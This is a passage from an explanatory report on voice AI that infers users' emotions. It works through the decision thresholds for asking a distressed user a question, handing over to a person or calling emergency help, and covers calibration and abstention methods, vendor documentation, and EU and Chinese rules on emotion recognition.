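which requires a probability above 58%. Between 33% and 58%, an app that compared the handover only with silence would bring in a person too soon.

Nobody has measured the values in the table, so a developer should check how much the answer depends on them. If the question helps only half as much as the table assumes, the threshold for asking rises from 5% to 9%. If it is also twice as annoying, the threshold rises to 17%, still below 20%. The case for asking is therefore fairly robust, at least the first time. An app that asked every evening would soon annoy people by far more than one unit.

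An emergency call needs a separate calculation, because it is a response to danger and most distressed people aren't in danger. Suppose that sending help prevents 600 units of harm if the user's life is at risk and causes 200 if it isn't, partly by frightening the user when police arrive and delaying an ambulance for someone else. The app should then call only if the chance of danger is above 200 / 800, or 25%, which is five times the threshold for asking the question. If one distressed user in 100 is in immediate danger, a 20% chance of distress means only a 0.2% chance of danger. That is far too low to justify calling an ambulance, although a 20% chance of distress is high enough to justify asking the question.

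The threshold for an emergency call depends on how much harm the help would avoid. If it would avoid 3,800 units, the threshold would fall to 5%, the same as for the question. A flat voice would still fall far short of that, but a user who said she had taken an overdose would exceed it whatever her tone.

### Using the answer

The question also gives the app better evidence for its next decision. Suppose 60% of distressed users would say something revealing in reply, such as "I haven't really slept since the funeral", and 5% of other users would say something that sounds similar. After a revealing answer, the probability of distress is

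$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.12}{0.16} = 75\%$$

That is above 58%, so the app should offer to bring in a person. If she instead says "Fine, honestly", the probability falls to about 10%. This is still above the 5% threshold for the original question, but asking again would be more annoying and less likely to help. If asking again did 3 units of harm and prevented 10, it would need a probability of 23%. The app should therefore drop the subject and let her return to it if she wants.

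A developer would probably have to state these rules explicitly, since the agent Mangla tested did much better when its instructions included the relevant rule. The consequences of a mistake also depend on the service. A question that suits a companion app could be intrusive on a call to a pizza shop, and a bank's fraud agent can justifiably hand over a call at a lower probability because a coerced transfer may be impossible to reverse.

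### Calibration

The rule works only if the system is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is correct. Of the clips it labels with 70% confidence, the label should be correct for about 70%.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) describes as the average gap between a model's predicted probabilities and its actual accuracy at different levels of confidence. To calculate it, researchers sort the predictions into groups by confidence:

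$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Group *b* contains *n*₍b₎ of the *N* predictions. If a model makes 60 predictions with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and makes 40 with 60% confidence and gets 50% right, its error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16.

*Emotion as a Distribution* (September 2026) tested the calibration of an emotion recogniser that combines several kinds of input. The recogniser's confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average (an expected calibration error of about 0.20).

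If the companion app made an error of that size, estimating a 65% probability of distress when the true probability was 45%, it would hand the user over to a person. That would have a net benefit of 5.3 units, compared with 8.5 for asking the question. Overconfidence can also make small probabilities too small. If the app estimated 2% when the true probability was 10%, it wouldn't ask the question, even though asking would be well worthwhile.

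Developers can often correct overconfidence without retraining the recogniser. In temperature scaling, a standard method, they divide the recogniser's scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. For the earlier example, "You didn't call", dividing the scores by 2 lowers the probability of fear from 57% to 47%, and raises sadness from 35% to 36% and neutral from 8% to 17%. Fear is still the most probable emotion, so accuracy stays the same.

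Developers need labelled recordings from people like the service's users to choose the constant. A recogniser calibrated on calls in which a third of people are distressed will overestimate the probability of distress on a line where hardly anyone is distressed. If listeners provide the labels, even a perfectly calibrated 20% is the chance that listeners would hear distress, not the chance that the speaker feels it.

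Calibration alone doesn't make a system useful. If 10% of users are distressed, a program that outputs "10%" for every clip is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish distressed users from the rest.

### Abstention

A system can also abstain, declining to name an emotion when it is too unsure. Researchers judge this by comparing coverage, the share of clips the system answers, with its error rate on those answers. *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* uses coverage at risk, the largest share of inputs a model can answer while keeping its error rate below a chosen limit. That study concerned general questions about audio, but the measure would suit a phone service where, say, one wrong reading in ten is acceptable.

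The recogniser in *Emotion as a Distribution* spreads its prediction over a grid of nine levels of valence and nine of arousal. It can put nearly all the probability in one of the 81 cells or scatter it widely. The study measured this spread as entropy:

$$H(P) = -\sum_i P_i \log P_i$$

When the recogniser abstained on the 20% of clips with the most scattered predictions, its accuracy on the rest rose from 70.5% to 74.3%. On 1,000 clips, it would make 295 errors without abstaining, or about 206 if it skipped 200 clips. The skipped clips would include about 89 errors, more than 200 random clips would, but most of the discarded readings, about 111, would have been correct.

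The classifier's ordinary confidence score picked out errors better than the spread did, whatever share of clips the system answered. A wide spread also didn't reliably indicate that human raters had found the clip ambiguous. A developer who wants a system to detect when a voice is ambiguous can't assume that a more elaborate prediction will let it do so.

A recogniser can also abstain partially, by returning a set of possible emotions that gets larger when its reading is less certain. *Coverage-Guaranteed Speech Emotion Recognition via Calibrated Uncertainty-Adaptive Prediction Sets* (2025) applies this approach, which is known as conformal prediction. In the simplest version, a developer collects 99 labelled clips and notes the probability the recogniser gave to each clip's correct label. The tenth-lowest of these probabilities becomes the cut-off, and the recogniser then lists every emotion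 with a probability at least that high. For new clips of the same kind, the list will include the correct label at least 90% of the time.

With a cut-off of 20%, the result for "You didn't call" would be "fear or sadness". This is useful to an agent, which can rule out a cheerful reply and ask a question that would tell fear from sadness.

The guarantee applies to the average over all clips, not to each emotion separately. If 5% of callers are frightened, the lists could leave out fear for every one of them and still be right 95% of the time. The guarantee also fails if new calls differ from the clips used to set the cut-off. Large drops in accuracy on unfamiliar datasets suggest that this will happen often.

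When a recogniser abstains, the app still has to respond, and it should rely on information other than the voice. If 10% of its users are distressed in the evening, that rate alone exceeds the 5% threshold for asking an open question. The reading of the user's tone matters much more when deciding whether to involve another person, which requires strong evidence.

### What developers document

OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) describes one of the five responses. It says GPT-Realtime-2 is better than earlier models at adjusting its own tone, for example by speaking calmly while resolving an issue or empathetically when a user is frustrated. The announcement reports that the model scored 15.2% higher than GPT-Realtime-1.5 on reasoning about audio and 13.8% higher on following instructions in conversation. It gives no results for recognising emotion, so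 a developer can't tell from it how often the model would detect a user's frustration.

OpenAI also runs classifiers during live sessions and can halt conversations flagged as breaking its rules on harmful content. This protects against misuse, but ending a conversation is no substitute for handing a distressed user over to a person. Developers who want a handover have to build it themselves.

Google's 2025 developer documentation for Gemini's native-audio models includes an optional setting called "affective dialog", which similarly adapts the style of the reply to the user's expression and tone. Like OpenAI's description, this covers how the system talks, not which actions it should take.

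Hume AI gives developers the readings themselves. Its Audio Decisions API, released in November 2026, takes a question about a recording and returns probabilities for the possible answers. A companion app could ask whether the speaker sounds distressed and use the probability directly in the decision rule. Hume also sells live measurements of vocal expression and suggests using them to guide an agent's next response, tone or pace. According to its documentation, developers can convert the scores into text and give them to an ordinary language model, so even a cascade could receive some information about tone.

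Hume says that its expression models had the highest overall AUC of 11 systems in an audio evaluation. But AUC depends only on how a system ranks clips, so poor calibration doesn't lower it. Suppose a system gives two distressed speakers probabilities of 90% and 80%, and two calm speakers 70% and 65%. Its AUC is a perfect 1, but all four speakers exceed the 58% threshold, so an app that used the probabilities uncorrected would hand all of them over. The difference between ranking and labelling may also help explain why Hume's speech prosody service recognised none of the fearful clips in VocalAffectBench. A service can give fearful clips higher fear scores than other clips and still never score fear highest among the emotions. Buyers therefore need to check the probabilities on their own calls, even if the AUC is high.

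### The EU's restrictions

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data comes from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, which can include the voice. A system that infers sadness only from a transcript would generally fall outside the definition.

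According to the Act's preamble, detecting an obvious feature of a voice, such as shouting or whispering, isn't emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. A voice agent could register that the user's voice is flat without meeting the definition, but concluding that she was sad probably would meet it. The preamble also excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer couldn't use a voice agent to monitor whether its staff sounded discouraged. A bank could still analyse a customer's voice, because the customer isn't at work or at school. The uses Hume advertises include measuring vocal expression in job interviews and reviewing changes of tone in sales calls. A European employer that used these tools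 to infer how an applicant or a salesperson felt would probably break the ban.

Where emotion recognition is legal, Article 50(3) requires the organisation using it to tell people that it is being used on them. According to Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me*, this applies whether the system analyses them live or someone reviews the results afterwards. Some systems that the law permits for detecting or investigating crime are exempt. Telling people that they are talking to an AI is a separate duty, so a notice saying "I'm a virtual assistant" wouldn't be enough.

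This affects the least explicit of the five responses. An app that softens its voice because the user sounds sad may have inferred her feelings from biometric data, even though it never mentions them. It is less clear whether a general voice model counts as an emotion recognition system, because the definition depends on the system's purpose and adjusting to mood is just one of the model's abilities.

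A 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus changed several of the Act's deadlines. As of December 2026, the position is as follows:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Definition of emotion recognition, and the ban at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform people exposed to emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems, including those for emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |

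FEDIL's *AI Act update* gives the first date and COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI* the second. The amendment delayed the duty to add machine-readable marking to AI-generated content for systems already on the market, but *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that it didn't delay the other transparency duties. The requirements for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms the new date for biometric systems. The ban and the duty to inform therefore already apply, while the more detailed obligations for high-risk systems are a year away. The Act also covers companies outside the EU that sell their systems there, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

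### China's duty to notice

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services*, in force since 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, by voice or otherwise. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, reported that the rules require platforms to detect emotional distress. In Zhong (2026), *Setting Safety Boundaries for "AI Companionship"*, the engineer Zheng Qinghua says that they require a mechanism for recognising the user's state.

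In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) published a draft requiring providers to be able to recognise users' states and to assess their emotions and dependence on the service. The final version, translated in full by the law firm City-Yuwa (*Interim Measures*, 2026), dropped that wording. Article 13 instead requires providers to identify the safety risks that users face, while protecting their privacy. If a provider finds that a user is showing extreme emotion, the service must respond with calming content and encourage the user to seek help.

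Article 23 requires a provider's safety assessment to cover how it identifies and responds to users in extreme states. This limits the incentive not to look for extreme emotion, which might otherwise arise from a rule that applies only when a provider finds it. In practice, a companion service needs some way to detect severe distress. The rules don't require it to analyse the voice or estimate ordinary moods, and a flat "I'm fine" would hardly count as extreme.

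The required responses become stronger as the danger increases, much as the decision rule suggests. When a user shows extreme emotion, the provider must respond with comforting words. It must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact only when it finds clear signs of self-harm, another threat to life or health, or a major financial loss. The draft also required a person to take over the conversation when a user explicitly spoke of suicide, but the final version doesn't.

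Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that customer service, work assistants and education are exempt if they don't involve continuing emotional interaction. Most of the bank and insurance agents described earlier would therefore have no duty under these rules to notice a frightened caller. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when a violation harms someone's life or health. Breaking the EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

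Chinese and European rules differ most sharply in education. Yicai's *As AI Begins to Capture Human Emotions* (2026) describes a Chinese AI tutor that adjusts its wording and pace partly according to a student's emotional state. Its developer says it tracks that state in real time from both sound and meaning. China's rules for companion services neither require nor forbid such tracking if the tutor offers no continuing emotional relationship. A European school that used the tutor to infer students' emotions from their voices would break the ban unless it had a medical or safety reason.

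A companion app used at home can follow both sets of rules. It could tell users that it analyses their voices, ask an open question when someone sounds flat, and contact another person only when there are clear signs of danger. An employer's wellbeing assistant in Europe has less freedom, because the exceptions for medical and safety reasons probably don't cover checking employees' general mood. It could still ask every employee "What was today like?", since that doesn't require it to infer anything from their voices.
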